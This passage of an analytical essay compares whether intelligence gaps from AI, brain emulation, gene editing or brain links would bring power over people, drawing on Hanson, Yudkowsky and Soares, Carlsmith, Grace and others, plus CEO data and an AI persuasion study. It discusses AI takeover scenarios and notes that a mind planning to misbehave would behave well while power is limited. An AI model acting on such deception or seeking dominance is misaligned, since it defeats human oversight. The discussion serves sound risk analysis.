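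A copied brain may also be hard to improve. Hanson compares uploading to moving a program to a new kind of computer without understanding how it works, so the programmer learns nothing about how to make it better. Sotala accepts that most of his advantages shrink if minds are hard to understand and modify, and he expects this to be a bigger problem for uploads than for an AI designed to be easy to read. Today's neural networks lack that advantage too, because engineers train them instead of designing each part. Shulman's alternative is trial and error on copies, although he expects most early attempts to leave them impaired or mentally ill. The difficulty of improving uploads weakens the case that they would become ever cleverer, but it doesn't affect Hanson's wage argument or Karnofsky's arithmetic, which both use unmodified copies of a mind.

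Scarce hardware is a more general limit, because every copy needs a computer. If good chips are in short supply, a mind that could in theory have a billion copies might have a few thousand. This limit depends partly on timing. Sotala points out that if hardware improves faster than the software for minds, there could be far more computing power than necessary when the first digital mind arrives. Karnofsky's estimate is similar, because a company that has just trained an AI already has the computers to run it. A shortage would slow copying and give more power to whoever owns the chips. But it would not give edited people the same advantage as digital minds, because chips cannot produce a second adult with the same training.

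### What edited people and linked groups would lack

A gene-edited lawyer might be better than any other lawyer and win all the best cases. She still couldn't take everyone's work, because she is one person with the same hours in a day as anyone else. Wages could fall if parents had many such children, but only as fast as those children grew up, and no lender could finance a million more by next year. Hanson thought the selection of values he described would be too slow among ordinary humans to keep up with a changing economy.

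Gene-edited people could make discoveries faster than others, and a small number of them might come to run governments and companies. But they could not suddenly outnumber everyone else. Edited soldiers would still fear death, since nobody could restore them from a backup, and an edited dictator would grow old and have to rely on officers who might turn against him.

Human clones come closest to a family of copies. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of notes on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, describes hypothetical clans of genetically identical people. The patient and loyal clans prosper because their members stick together and invest in the next generation. Such a clan might have some of a superorganism's solidarity, but it would still have to raise each new member from infancy, and each would have different experiences growing up.

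Brain-linked groups are harder to classify. Sotala discusses James Bach's claim that companies, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would add to their power without changing its nature. He answers that an organisation can add members to do more work in parallel, but cannot make any of them think faster. Organisations also become less efficient as they grow, and factions can replace the organisation's goals with their own. Brain links might reduce misunderstandings between members, and links close enough to merge minds might prevent factions. But someone would still have to recruit and train each person, and the group could not replace a disloyal member with an earlier copy.

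For these reasons, the second view implies that the power gained from an intelligence gap depends in practice on how the gap was produced. For gaps of equal size, this holds only if the comparison is between single minds, because an upload could be copied to make a million lawyers and an equally intelligent gene-edited person could not. If the copies count as part of the gap, the route matters only because it determines who can build such a capable group.

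## The view that human descent makes the difference

Supporters of the third view distinguish AI from uploaded, edited and linked people. They think the effect of an intelligence gap on other people depends on what the more intelligent mind wants, and that a mind which began as a person starts out wanting human things. Hanson's uploaded lawyer and an AI that drafts contracts could both take over a profession, since anyone with enough computers could copy either one. Supporters would still much rather share a world with the lawyer, because she grew up in a family, has friends, and would probably be horrified by a plan that left everyone else to starve.

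People who hold this view can accept that equal intelligence gaps give equal ability to dominate. They claim that human descent affects how a mind would use that ability, and so whether everyone else would survive and keep a say in decisions. For the claim to hold, a human-derived mind has to start with ordinary human values and keep them once it is very powerful. Most arguments for the view concern the first condition, while most arguments against it concern the second.

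### Smarter people before smarter machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. "It" is a superhuman AI made with anything like present methods. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the book's online supplement, proposes a use for the time that shutting down AI development would provide. Biotechnologists would make human researchers smarter, and those researchers would then have years or decades to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI want what its makers meant it to want.

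Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution to the alignment problem from an attractive mistake, and compare them to alchemists who fooled themselves about making gold. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting ideas to work when they wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI clever enough to do the same job would already be dangerous, and nobody would know how to check its answer. They trust people more and call humans "pre-aligned", because even the cleverest have the same basic social motives and kind of brain as the rest of us. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page of the supplement, adds that people can usually follow one another's reasoning and have some chance of telling kind people from those who are "somewhat sociopathic".

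The supplement says the candidates should already be visibly altruistic, their intelligence should rise slowly, and they should work in an institution with good incentives. Even then, it says, people may reasonably fear a power grab. It also says the researchers would not have to remain stable while growing into minds millions of times larger than ours. The comparison is therefore between humans with a small intelligence advantage and an AI with an enormous one. That makes sense for someone choosing between the two projects, but it leaves open whether a person with an AI-sized advantage would be any safer than the AI.

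The condition about altruism is harder to meet than it looks. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to make people more intelligent, optimistically estimates that editing adults' brains could add at most two or three standard deviations of intelligence. He wants many people to be seven standard deviations above average, a level he puts at one person in a trillion, and he expects germline methods to achieve this. An institute can interview adults and choose them for their character, but it cannot do this with embryos, so users of germline methods would have to rely on upbringing.

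### What editing keeps and an emulation may lose

An edited child inherits a complete set of human motives, so nobody has to build them. Other people already carry the variants that raise intelligence scores, and the rest of the genome still produces a brain that can feel fear, affection and shame. Brain-to-brain links also leave each member's drives in place, although a group can decide on something that none of its members wanted. Benson-Tilsen contrasts these methods with emulation, which he calls "a 0-to-1 move". An emulation project starts with an empty computer and has to put in everything that makes someone a person, so it could leave out something such as the capacity for pity.

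He calls this danger value drift and thinks it is much greater for emulations than for the other routes. But a faulty copy hasn't drifted in the usual sense, because it never had the original's values.

A copy of a human brain could be faulty in several ways, including having the wrong values. Much of what drives a person depends on structures below the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Benson-Tilsen points out that these regions carry more of our values and vary more in their physiology than the cortex does, so modeling them would take much more work. A project under pressure could therefore reproduce a person's reasoning first and fail to reproduce what they care about.

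The rules of learning are another weak point, because a brain rewires itself as it works. Scientists have good equations for how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but they know far less about the changes that build up over hours and days. Antidepressants, hormones and lost sleep show how strongly small chemical changes can affect mood and memory. An uploaded copy of a nurse might recognise photographs of her children and give sound advice on its first morning. But if its learning rules are slightly off, it may never become attached to a new patient or get over a bad shift, and after a year it could have lost her kindness while keeping her training.

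When builders can't measure how some part of the brain works, they may also train a neural network to stand in for it and adjust the network until the whole system performs well. But they can score whether a system is useful much more easily than whether it is human, so each substitution could make the copy more capable and less like the person. Partial copies of this kind might also speed up ordinary AI.

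Daniel Eth is more optimistic. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argues that small errors might be tolerable because the brain withstands small disturbances, and that psychologists and psychiatrists already have methods for spotting antisocial tendencies. People who lose a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, but this is evidence about reasoning. The errors that matter most here are changes in temperament, which can remain after a head injury even when a person recovers fluent speech.

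Eth compares three kinds of machine: AI that programmers design from scratch, AI loosely based on the brain, and emulation. He adopts Bostrom's idea that brain-inspired AI is the most dangerous. It is messier than a designed program, so engineers would find it harder to give it the values they chose, and unlike an emulation, it has no compassion of its own. Expected safety follows a J-shaped curve as machines become more like a human brain, falling at first as the design gets messier and rising steeply only near a full copy.

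The curve shows Eth's expectations rather than data, but it exposes a weakness in the idea that human descent makes the difference, because a nearly human mind may be much less safe than a human one. A botched emulation would in effect be a brain-inspired AI, at the bottom of the J. The left-hand end of the curve has also changed since 2017, because companies now train large networks that are messy but don't have human motives built in. These networks learn from vast amounts of human writing, though Yudkowsky and Soares think this teaches them to sound like us while leaving their motives alien.

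Eth would like emulation to come first. He expects the public to prefer uploading people more ethical than themselves, and he notes that seven billion human-level minds already exist and none has taken over the world. But a single person can't become a workforce overnight, as an emulation could. Eth admits that selection might work quite differently under the conditions Hanson describes, where employers copy whoever earns the most. Hanson expects such workers to be patient, law-abiding and careful, which would help. But their firms would compete harder than ours do, so they might neglect safety when building the next AI.

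Even an accurate copy might not deserve more trust than an AI. Developers can inspect an AI's internals, test it repeatedly and change its design, and they will have put much more effort into making it trustworthy than anyone has put into a particular human. They could inspect an emulation too, but they would have to make sense of a tangled structure that no one designed. The uploaded person would also wake up in a situation no human has ever faced, with copies of herself at work and her own mind open to editing. Decades of good conduct in an ordinary life would be some evidence of how she would cope, but perhaps not much.

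### Cleverer without being wiser

Benson-Tilsen has argued both sides of the case for his own project, human intelligence amplification (HIA). *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) gives his reasons for thinking that HIA would make AI less likely to kill everyone. One is a reversal test. Few people think that making humanity stupider would reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if our present level of intelligence were the safest one possible, so a higher level is probably safer. He says this isn't a proof, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), which collects the objections, includes a decent answer to it. The present level may be special because our institutions have adapted to people about as clever as we are.

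Another of his reasons is that good results take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. If so, extra intelligence should help people trying to do good more than people content to do damage. Persson and Savulescu start from almost the same premise, that harm is easier than good, but conclude that cleverer populations are more dangerous. Which conclusion follows depends on what the would-be destroyers already know. If they already have the means of mass killing, extra intelligence mostly helps the people trying to stop them, but if they still lack a few hard ideas, it may also help them find those.

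Benson-Tilsen relies on wide access to prevent abuses of power, arguing that a moral majority usually restrains the few who want to do something terrible. If only a small group can use a powerful technology, bad people might capture it, or the people who have it might start to behave badly. If everyone can use it, the majority grows stronger too. This is a good reason to share the technology, but the protection comes from closing the intelligence gap. The argument gives no reason to trust the more intelligent group while a gap exists, and one would exist for as long as only a few people had been edited.

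He doesn't believe many of the objections in part 2, at least as he states them there, though he says some give him "real pause". His definition of intelligence leaves out kindness, emotional regulation and conscientiousness. In practice people would raise IQ, because they can measure it, and might produce people who were more capable but no wiser. He compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

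The most serious objections to this view seem to concern upbringing. Society might be worse at teaching ethics to people far outside the usual range of intelligence, finding them friends, and noticing when they were lying or wrong. Parents who adopt a controversial technique may be more reckless than most and pass that trait on, and children who are persecuted may grow up bitter. The first generation of edited children might also form a close community whose members all make the same mistakes. A human genome gives a child the capacity for affection and shame, but people learn restraint partly from others who see through their excuses, and an edited child might soon be too intelligent for any adult to do that.

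A commenter under the same post offers rough evidence that judgement doesn't keep pace with intelligence. The commenter estimates that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, a figure later revised downwards, and observes that almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. This doesn't show that they lack judgement, since some may have considered the dangers and disagreed, or may just prefer their jobs. It does suggest that a large number of very clever people would not automatically take up the problem Yudkowsky and Soares want them to work on.

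### Other people's values without limits

*An even deeper atheism* (Joe Carlsmith, 2024) asks how many humans one of Yudkowsky's arguments against AI would also apply to. Yudkowsky holds that human value is fragile. If boredom were removed from human values, for example, the future might consist of one perfect experience repeated forever, which he would regard as worthless. His argument relies on a version of Goodhart's law: two goals can agree about ordinary choices and still disagree completely about the best one. A holidaymaker comparing a few nearby resorts may do well to pick the sunniest, but someone who searches the whole planet for sunshine will end up in a desert. A very powerful mind searches a vast range of possible futures, so even a small mistake in its goals could ruin the result.

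Carlsmith points out that people differ in the same small ways. Some of his friends would be quite happy with endless repetition, or with blissful lives inside a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would wreck the future much as an AI that wanted only paperclips would. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible and one who wants as little suffering as possible give to the same charities and may well write for the same blogs. But with unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, and shared biology doesn't make those wishes compatible.

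A defender could reply that people would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", and Yudkowsky's own account of AI makes it harder to believe. According to Yudkowsky, a mind's false beliefs get corrected because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing comparable corrects its goals. A mind that makes its values more consistent could therefore end up with almost any values, depending on which ones it started with. People also have inconsistent values and start with different ones. Their starting values are surely closer to each other's than to an AI's, but nobody has shown how close they must be for people to end up agreeing.

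Carlsmith thinks a great many other people would do far better than paperclip machines, first of all because they wouldn't kill everyone. This helps supporters of the view a lot, since most people would rather live under rules they hated than not live at all. But it reduces the view to a claim about survival, and everyone else could still lose all say.

He suggests thinking less about whose values are right and more about the balance of power. People have always wanted different things, and they live together partly because they share some norms and partly because no one is strong enough to ignore everyone else. But a balance of power isn't enough by itself, since a fair contest between machines that want staples and machines that want drawing pins would have no place for people. Those who care about human welfare need enough power to protect it, though they don't have to rule.

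A reader of the essay objects that if differing values were reason enough to fear new minds, population growth would be bad for you, because every baby grows up to want something slightly different from what you want. Population growth doesn't seem to be bad for you, and the reader expects much the same of AIs that live among us and trade with us. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks more minds with different goals must always make matters worse, but it is weaker when the intelligence gap is large. Babies start out helpless and gain influence slowly, among people who can still outvote them. The reader also concedes that an AI coalition against humans could end badly.

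### Strange descendants

Hanson thinks the whole comparison rests on a mistake about the future of ordinary people. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he assumes that human beings can absorb very different cultures, that cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have values we would find alien, even if nobody builds an advanced AI, and that some of them may be alive at the same time as us and stronger than we are.

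He says the usual story of an AI takeover adds three things to this. The descendants are made of metal and mathematics, the change is faster (implausibly so, he thinks), and a single machine takes over, which makes it less likely that obsolete humans keep their property. He asks whether the material can really matter so much. People who replied said they worried far less about human descendants because those would still share more of our values, but he thought they couldn't explain much about why.

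*Why would making humans smarter help?* does suggest as an explanation that people share a brain architecture and a set of emotions. Hanson has a reply in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for *Quillette*. He counts anything that codes for our behaviour and our descendants' behaviour as "genes", and says that most of this has been culture for the last ten thousand years. He argues that we are now passing on our habits of law, friendship, music and inquiry to AIs, so they are literally our descendants. He compares fearing them for being strange to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case the people in space one day outnumber those at home.

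The analogy with settlers in space is incomplete because the settlers would still have human bodies. Children's brains lead them to want company, approval and fair treatment before they absorb a culture, and it isn't clear how much of the culture would take hold in a mind without those wants. An AI could learn everything people have written about friendship without wanting a friend. Hanson also says that natural selection favours instincts to prefer descendants, even very different ones. That may be true, but it explains how instincts spread and doesn't give anyone a reason to welcome a successor that would kill them.

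He has a stronger case when he doubts that human birth guarantees safety. He asks readers how sure they are that human descendants would be much less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations if culture changed far faster than it does now. Younger people have taken over from their elders many times without getting rid of them, which is encouraging. But those transitions were slow, and the old still held much of the property and had raised their successors themselves. A gap that opened within a few years would remove some of those protections, whether the newcomers were edited people or machines.

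### Evidence about values at the start and under power

Researchers could already get some evidence about whether edited people would share our values from the start by comparing siblings, who inherit different mixes of the variants that raise test scores. If siblings with more of these variants are just as generous and honest as the others, editing for intelligence probably doesn't change motives within the ordinary range. This would be weaker evidence about a combination of variants that no living person has ever had. Someone could also deliberately edit a child for obedience, and that child would be human but lack the usual motives.

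Emulations would need a different test. Scientists could begin with animals and check whether an emulated mouse still cares for its young and learns what to fear after the emulation has run for weeks. A human copy would be harder to check because the usual plan for scanning destroys the brain, so the original person wouldn't be there for comparison. Family and friends would have to judge the copy over months, since one with faulty learning might behave perfectly for the first hour. With an AI, the best evidence would be good conduct in situations far from its training and an inspection of its inner workings that confirmed the motives it claimed to have.

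Evidence that values last is much harder to get. An emulation that keeps improving itself risks damaging its values with every change. If each change carried an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance of getting through a hundred changes without damage would be about 37 per cent. Eth expects emulations to avoid changes that would turn them into people they didn't want to be. That should prevent large errors, but small ones could get through, because a mind already slightly altered by earlier changes would judge each new one. A gene-edited person can't rewrite herself so easily, so her values have fewer chances to drift in this way.

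Power can also change a person who hasn't been modified. Many rulers became crueller, but people who fight their way to power are an unrepresentative sample. People who gained it by accident, such as heirs to thrones, would be better evidence. Even they depended on soldiers, taxpayers and officials, so a king who behaved decently may have had good values or may only have had good reasons to be careful. To test the hypothesis that people would agree after long reflection, researchers could give groups with opposed moral views the same information and a great deal of time, then see whether they move closer together. If they did, it would modestly support the view that human descent makes the difference.

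The most important test of a mind would be to give it overwhelming power and see what it does, but nobody can run that test safely. A trial with limited power is safer but less informative, because a mind that meant to misbehave later would have every reason to behave well until then. This applies to edited or uploaded people as much as to AIs.

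## The view that intelligence alone brings limited power

People who hold the fourth view think power generally comes mostly from resources, institutions and position. Kings, for example, had power because soldiers, taxpayers and officials obeyed them, and probably few kings were the cleverest person at court. A mind far more intelligent than everyone else would still have to acquire those sources of power, no faster than outside conditions allowed. If they are right, none of the four routes leads to dominance through intelligence alone, and the size of an intelligence gap matters less than people who hold the other three views think.

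### Why thinking might not be enough

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticises "thinkism", the idea that only a shortage of thinking holds progress back. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about every published paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Someone has to run experiments, which give contradictory results and lead to more experiments. This is clearly true of biology, but better thinkers choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. The time this saves must vary a lot between fields, since a mathematician needs no laboratory and a study of human ageing takes decades.

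Kelly also denies that "smarter than humans" means anything definite. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, a calculator excels at arithmetic, and no single scale ranks them both against a person. Even if that is true, to gain power over people a mind only has to beat them at whatever decides the contest, such as designing weapons or winning customers.

In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, the writer Magnus Vinding complains that people define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, as Legg and Hutter did, and then argue as if more cognitive ability automatically meant more ability to achieve goals. He imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. He adds that most machines for producing and using energy already run at 15 to 40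 per cent of the maximum that physics allows, so nobody could double their efficiency more than a couple of times. People could build more power stations, but they would have to start with the tools and energy they already had.

These limits on how fast a whole economy can grow are less relevant to power over other people, because everyone in the example becomes cleverer together. If only a thousand people woke up with an IQ of 200, they might gain control of the existing cars and power stations without building more. Vinding finds such a takeover extremely hard to imagine, given how many people have to co-operate to keep the machinery running. But conquerors have often kept the previous regime's engineers and clerks at work, so the need for co-operation doesn't by itself protect whoever is in charge.

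François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, went further in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He thinks intelligence is always suited to a particular body and environment, and says that a human brain put into an octopus would probably not survive more than a few days. He also argues that most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our heads, in language, books, tools and other people, so a brilliant person born in the wrong place achieves little. The octopus example is slightly unfair, since no company would build an AI for a setting the AI couldn't cope with, but the point about books and tools is serious.

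Katja Grace, who argued that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, has also collected reasons to doubt that such a mind would take over. In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), she points out that an AI's rivals would be organisations with good software, not lone individuals. People who didn't trust the AI would also be slow to give it responsibility or property. And some tasks leave little room to do better than a competent person already does. Nobody, however intelligent, can play noughts and crosses better than a careful child. She presents these as gaps in the case for expecting disaster and doesn't claim that disaster won't happen.

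The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the institutional side of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, which is much slower. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange their buildings and the work done in them. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and they think people can decide how much of it to give a capable system. They also made the testable prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at persuading others to act against their own interests.

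### How clever powerful people are

Sweden has unusually good records for testing whether intelligence leads to power, because its armed forces examined nearly every young man at about 18, long before anyone knew who would hold power. The examiners tested each man's cognitive ability and measured his height, and a psychologist interviewed him to judge his noncognitive ability, which included persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the results for 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 with later records of companies and incomes. About 26,000 of the men had become chief executives.

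The median head of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83 per cent of men in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. Fewer than one in five had scored in the top 5 per cent. They stood out more in the interview, where the median was above 92 per cent of the population. When Adams and colleagues used these traits to predict who became a chief executive, noncognitive ability got 58 per cent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height the rest. On those weights, an extra centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point.

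More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median chief executive of a large company. About 18,000 of them had gone into management, so a lack of interest in business can't explain why they didn't reach the top. Pay was also only loosely related to the traits. Chief executives of large companies earned about 12 times as much as men outside the professions being compared, and still earned 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for all three traits. Adams and colleagues conclude that good traits seem necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

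Politicians are a closer match for power in the ordinary sense. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues used the same military tests to study Sweden's municipal politicians and national legislators. The politicians were cleverer and better suited to leadership than the people they represented, and this held among men from the same family background, so parties and voters do seem to reward ability. But a very large number of people are cleverer than the typical politician and hold no office.

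Researchers disagree about what happens among the highest earners. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men and found a strong overall link between cognitive ability and wages, but average ability stopped rising above about €60,000 a year, at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. A summary from the University of Amsterdam (2023) attributes top wages partly to luck and the social environment people are born into. Linköping University (2023) adds that differences in prestige among occupations such as accountant, doctor, judge and member of parliament were unrelated to differences in ability.

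The economist Marko Terviö did not find the same plateau in Finland. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) used similar conscript tests and earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. Average ability rose more and more steeply towards the top of the earnings range, and 29 per cent of the top 1 per cent of earners had the highest of nine test grades. The Finnish records replace the highest wages with a single typical figure, which should have made the curve look flatter than it was. Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery. His later paper with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg added Norway, with more than 350,000 men in each country. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the pattern was very similar in both countries and the slope was again steepest at the top.

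The Swedish plateau therefore looks like the exception, but the findings on the two sides are closer than the papers' titles suggest. In Finland and Norway, the top 1 per cent of earners scored on average one SD above men with median earnings, so in all three countries the typical top earner is bright but not extraordinary. About one man in six scores at least one SD above average.

Earnings are also a poor measure of power, and sometimes of ability. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm found that financial workers' pay in Sweden had risen sharply although their average talent had not improved, which suggests that they were paid more for where they worked. Discovery seems to follow ability more closely than earnings do. Terviö cites a Finnish study of patents in which about 7 per cent of men with the highest score for visual and spatial reasoning were inventors, compared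 with less than 1 per cent of men below the median. A group of highly intelligent people might therefore speed up discovery a great deal while having little power.

### Beyond the human range

The obvious reply is that all these men had ordinary human brains, thought at about the same speed, and had one body and one working day each. Differences of one or two standard deviations among them are tiny compared with the gap Bostrom had in mind when he compared people with gorillas. A trait can also look unimportant because everyone under study has plenty of it. For example, height is a poor predictor of which professional basketball player will score the most, but an average ten-year-old wouldn't score against them.

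A rough calculation from human evidence suggests that even very high intelligence would not bring dominance on its own. The median large-company chief in Sweden earns more than 99.9 per cent of the population, which is about 3.1 standard deviations (SDs) above average, but is slightly less than one SD above average in cognitive ability. That fits a correlation of about 0.3. If this relationship stayed linear at any level of ability and both traits were normally distributed, someone seven SDs above average in ability, the level Benson-Tilsen hopes germline methods will reach, would on average be 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 SDs above average in income. That would put them in the top 2 per cent, which is enough for a comfortable life but not for special influence.

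Some of these people would do far better than the group's average, however. On the same assumptions, roughly one in seven would earn as much as the median head of a large company, compared with one in a thousand of everyone else. A few thousand of them could fill a large share of a country's top jobs without planning to. Even a weak link between ability and success could therefore make a group powerful if its members were able and numerous enough.

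But there's no good reason to expect a straight line so far outside the data. The military tests put men into nine grades, and the highest grade contains about the top 4 per cent, so a man who was merely very bright got the same result as a genius. The line might curve upwards, as it already seems to in Finland and Norway, if extremely able people can do things that others can't do at all, or it might flatten if the remaining obstacles are other people's consent and trust. Lukas Gloor, whose essay Vinding criticises paragraph by paragraph, expects the agents with the greatest ability to achieve goals to shape the future, and sees no reason to think humans have reached the maximum. His first claim is nearly true by definition. Finding out whether cognitive ability alone lets agents shape the future requires cases from outside the human range.

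### Children and chimpanzees

The best-known case is the gap between humans and other apes. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging quantities and choosing a tool, the children and chimpanzees got about 68 per cent right and the orangutans 59 per cent. On social problems, such as copying a demonstrated solution or working out what someone was pointing at, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about half that.

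At that age, the children were already far better at learning from others but no better at working things out for themselves. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans dominate mainly because they learn from others, relying on skills that many generations have built up and that no individual could have invented alone. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior with nardoo, a local food plant, all around them. The Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare it safely. Burke and Wills were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they copied only part of the procedure, and the plant probably poisoned them slowly.

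Henrich's other examples include the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, who no longer knew how to make kayaks and bows after an epidemic killed many of their older people in the 1820s. The survivors had neither for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and taught them again. Their brains had not changed, and they had every reason to solve the problem.

This weakens the comparison with gorillas that supporters of route-independence rely on. If human power comes mostly from accumulated culture, it doesn't show what a big advantage in individual reasoning would bring. One reason for caution about the tests is that human experimenters gave them, which may have helped the children on the social problems. Another is that adults are much better than two-year-olds at physical reasoning, although nobody knows how much of that they owe to teaching.

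The ape comparison also gives some reason for concern, because a difference in social learning that can't have looked impressive at first eventually gave one species control over all the others. This took hundreds of thousands of years, but most of that time went into building up a culture that a new kind of mind could inherit. Companies train AI on an enormous amount of human writing before anyone uses it. An emulation would start with whatever its original knew, and an edited child would go to school. None of them would lack knowledge as Burke and Wills did, at least where someone has written it down. They would have more trouble getting knowledge that people pass on only by demonstration, and all of them would still need people to work with.

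### Talking people round

A newcomer without money or allies could get both if it were good enough at persuading people, so persuasion is a particularly useful test of the fourth view. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with some of the best human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. For comparison, some participants chatted with an AI about a neutral topic instead.

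Ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points more than the neutral chat did. The winners of a tournament among 1,154 such workers moved them by 7.2 points, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems beat them by 4.6 points, which is more than the 3.6 points between the debaters and the ordinary workers. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average. This is good evidence for the reply that human differences are small compared with the gaps that matter.

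Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by letting 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters improved by about one point, which could have been chance. Slowing the AI down worked much better. Normally it sent nearly 300 words in less than a second, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

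The AI's advantage in this setting therefore came from covering more material, with little sign that it understood its audience better. An emulation running at a hundred times human speed could do the same, but a gene-edited genius who types at an ordinary speed could not. She might have other persuasive skills, especially in person, that a text experiment wouldn't reveal.

The final experiment involved real money. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. This doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because giving a few pence to a children's charity isn't really acting against one's own interests. But the result makes it difficult to believe that trained people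 are close to the limit of how persuasive a text conversation can be.

How much power this would bring is a separate question. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to talk to a stranger as part of a paid study, whereas a finance minister has made no such agreement and can consult colleagues, advisers and lawyers before signing anything.

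The researchers find the wider consequences hard to predict. Persuasive AI could strengthen people who already have resources, such as governments and large companies, or the firms that decide which positions their models will argue for. They say it could also help small charities compete with richer rivals. In most of these cases, persuasion adds to influence that someone already has. An AI acting for itself would need to reach the right people repeatedly and keep them persuaded after they had talked to someone else. Existing systems could perhaps reach people repeatedly, since they can hold a great many conversations at once, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

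### Which routes bring more than ability

If resources and position determine how much power intelligence brings, the four routes compare differently than they did on speed and copying. A gene-edited child's main advantage would be ability, but she would also have her parents' money and a citizen's rights, so she could own a company or stand for election under existing law. However, the institutions she entered would choose leaders largely for other traits. In the Swedish data, cognitive ability had less than a third of the weight in predicting who became a chief executive, so editing only for intelligence would not change the factors with most of the weight.

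An AI has no such rights, and people may hesitate to trust it. But it starts out inside a company that already has data centres, money and customers, many of whom have connected the company's products to their own systems. Whether those resources serve the AI, the company or someone else depends on who controls the AI. An emulation would be in a partly similar position, since it would need someone's computers to run, and it would also remember how offices work and whom its original could rely on. Hanson's copied lawyer has no possessions, but her copies could staff a firm, which would spare her the need to recruit and organise other people, one of the most common obstacles for a clever individual.

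Linked groups would vary most in power, because their power depends on who their members are. A hundred linked graduate students would have little besides their ability. If a country's cabinet linked their brains, its members would still have the treasury, the police and the army, and even slightly better joint decisions would affect millions of people. Supporters of the fourth view would expect that cabinet to have far more power than a much more intelligent AI on an isolated computer. They should be less confident once the AI has a budget and many people who depend on it.

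## How large an advantage gene editing and embryo selection could give

A gene-edited person would have to rely mainly on ability, so her power over other people would depend on how much ability editing can add. Estimates for genetic methods range from under 3 IQ points to about 50. Most of that range comes from differences in how well a DNA test predicts intelligence and how far a clinic can raise the test result above average.

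### From a DNA test to IQ points

To build a polygenic score, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their height, test results or some other trait. At each of many places where human genomes differ, they estimate how strongly one version is associated with a higher value of the trait. To score a new person, they count their copies of each version and weight the counts by those estimates. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated that such scores explained about 5 per cent of differences in intelligence, compared with about 25 per cent for height.

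The square root of that share is the correlation between the score and the trait, written *r*. The expected gain is then:

$$\text{expected gain} = r \times S$$

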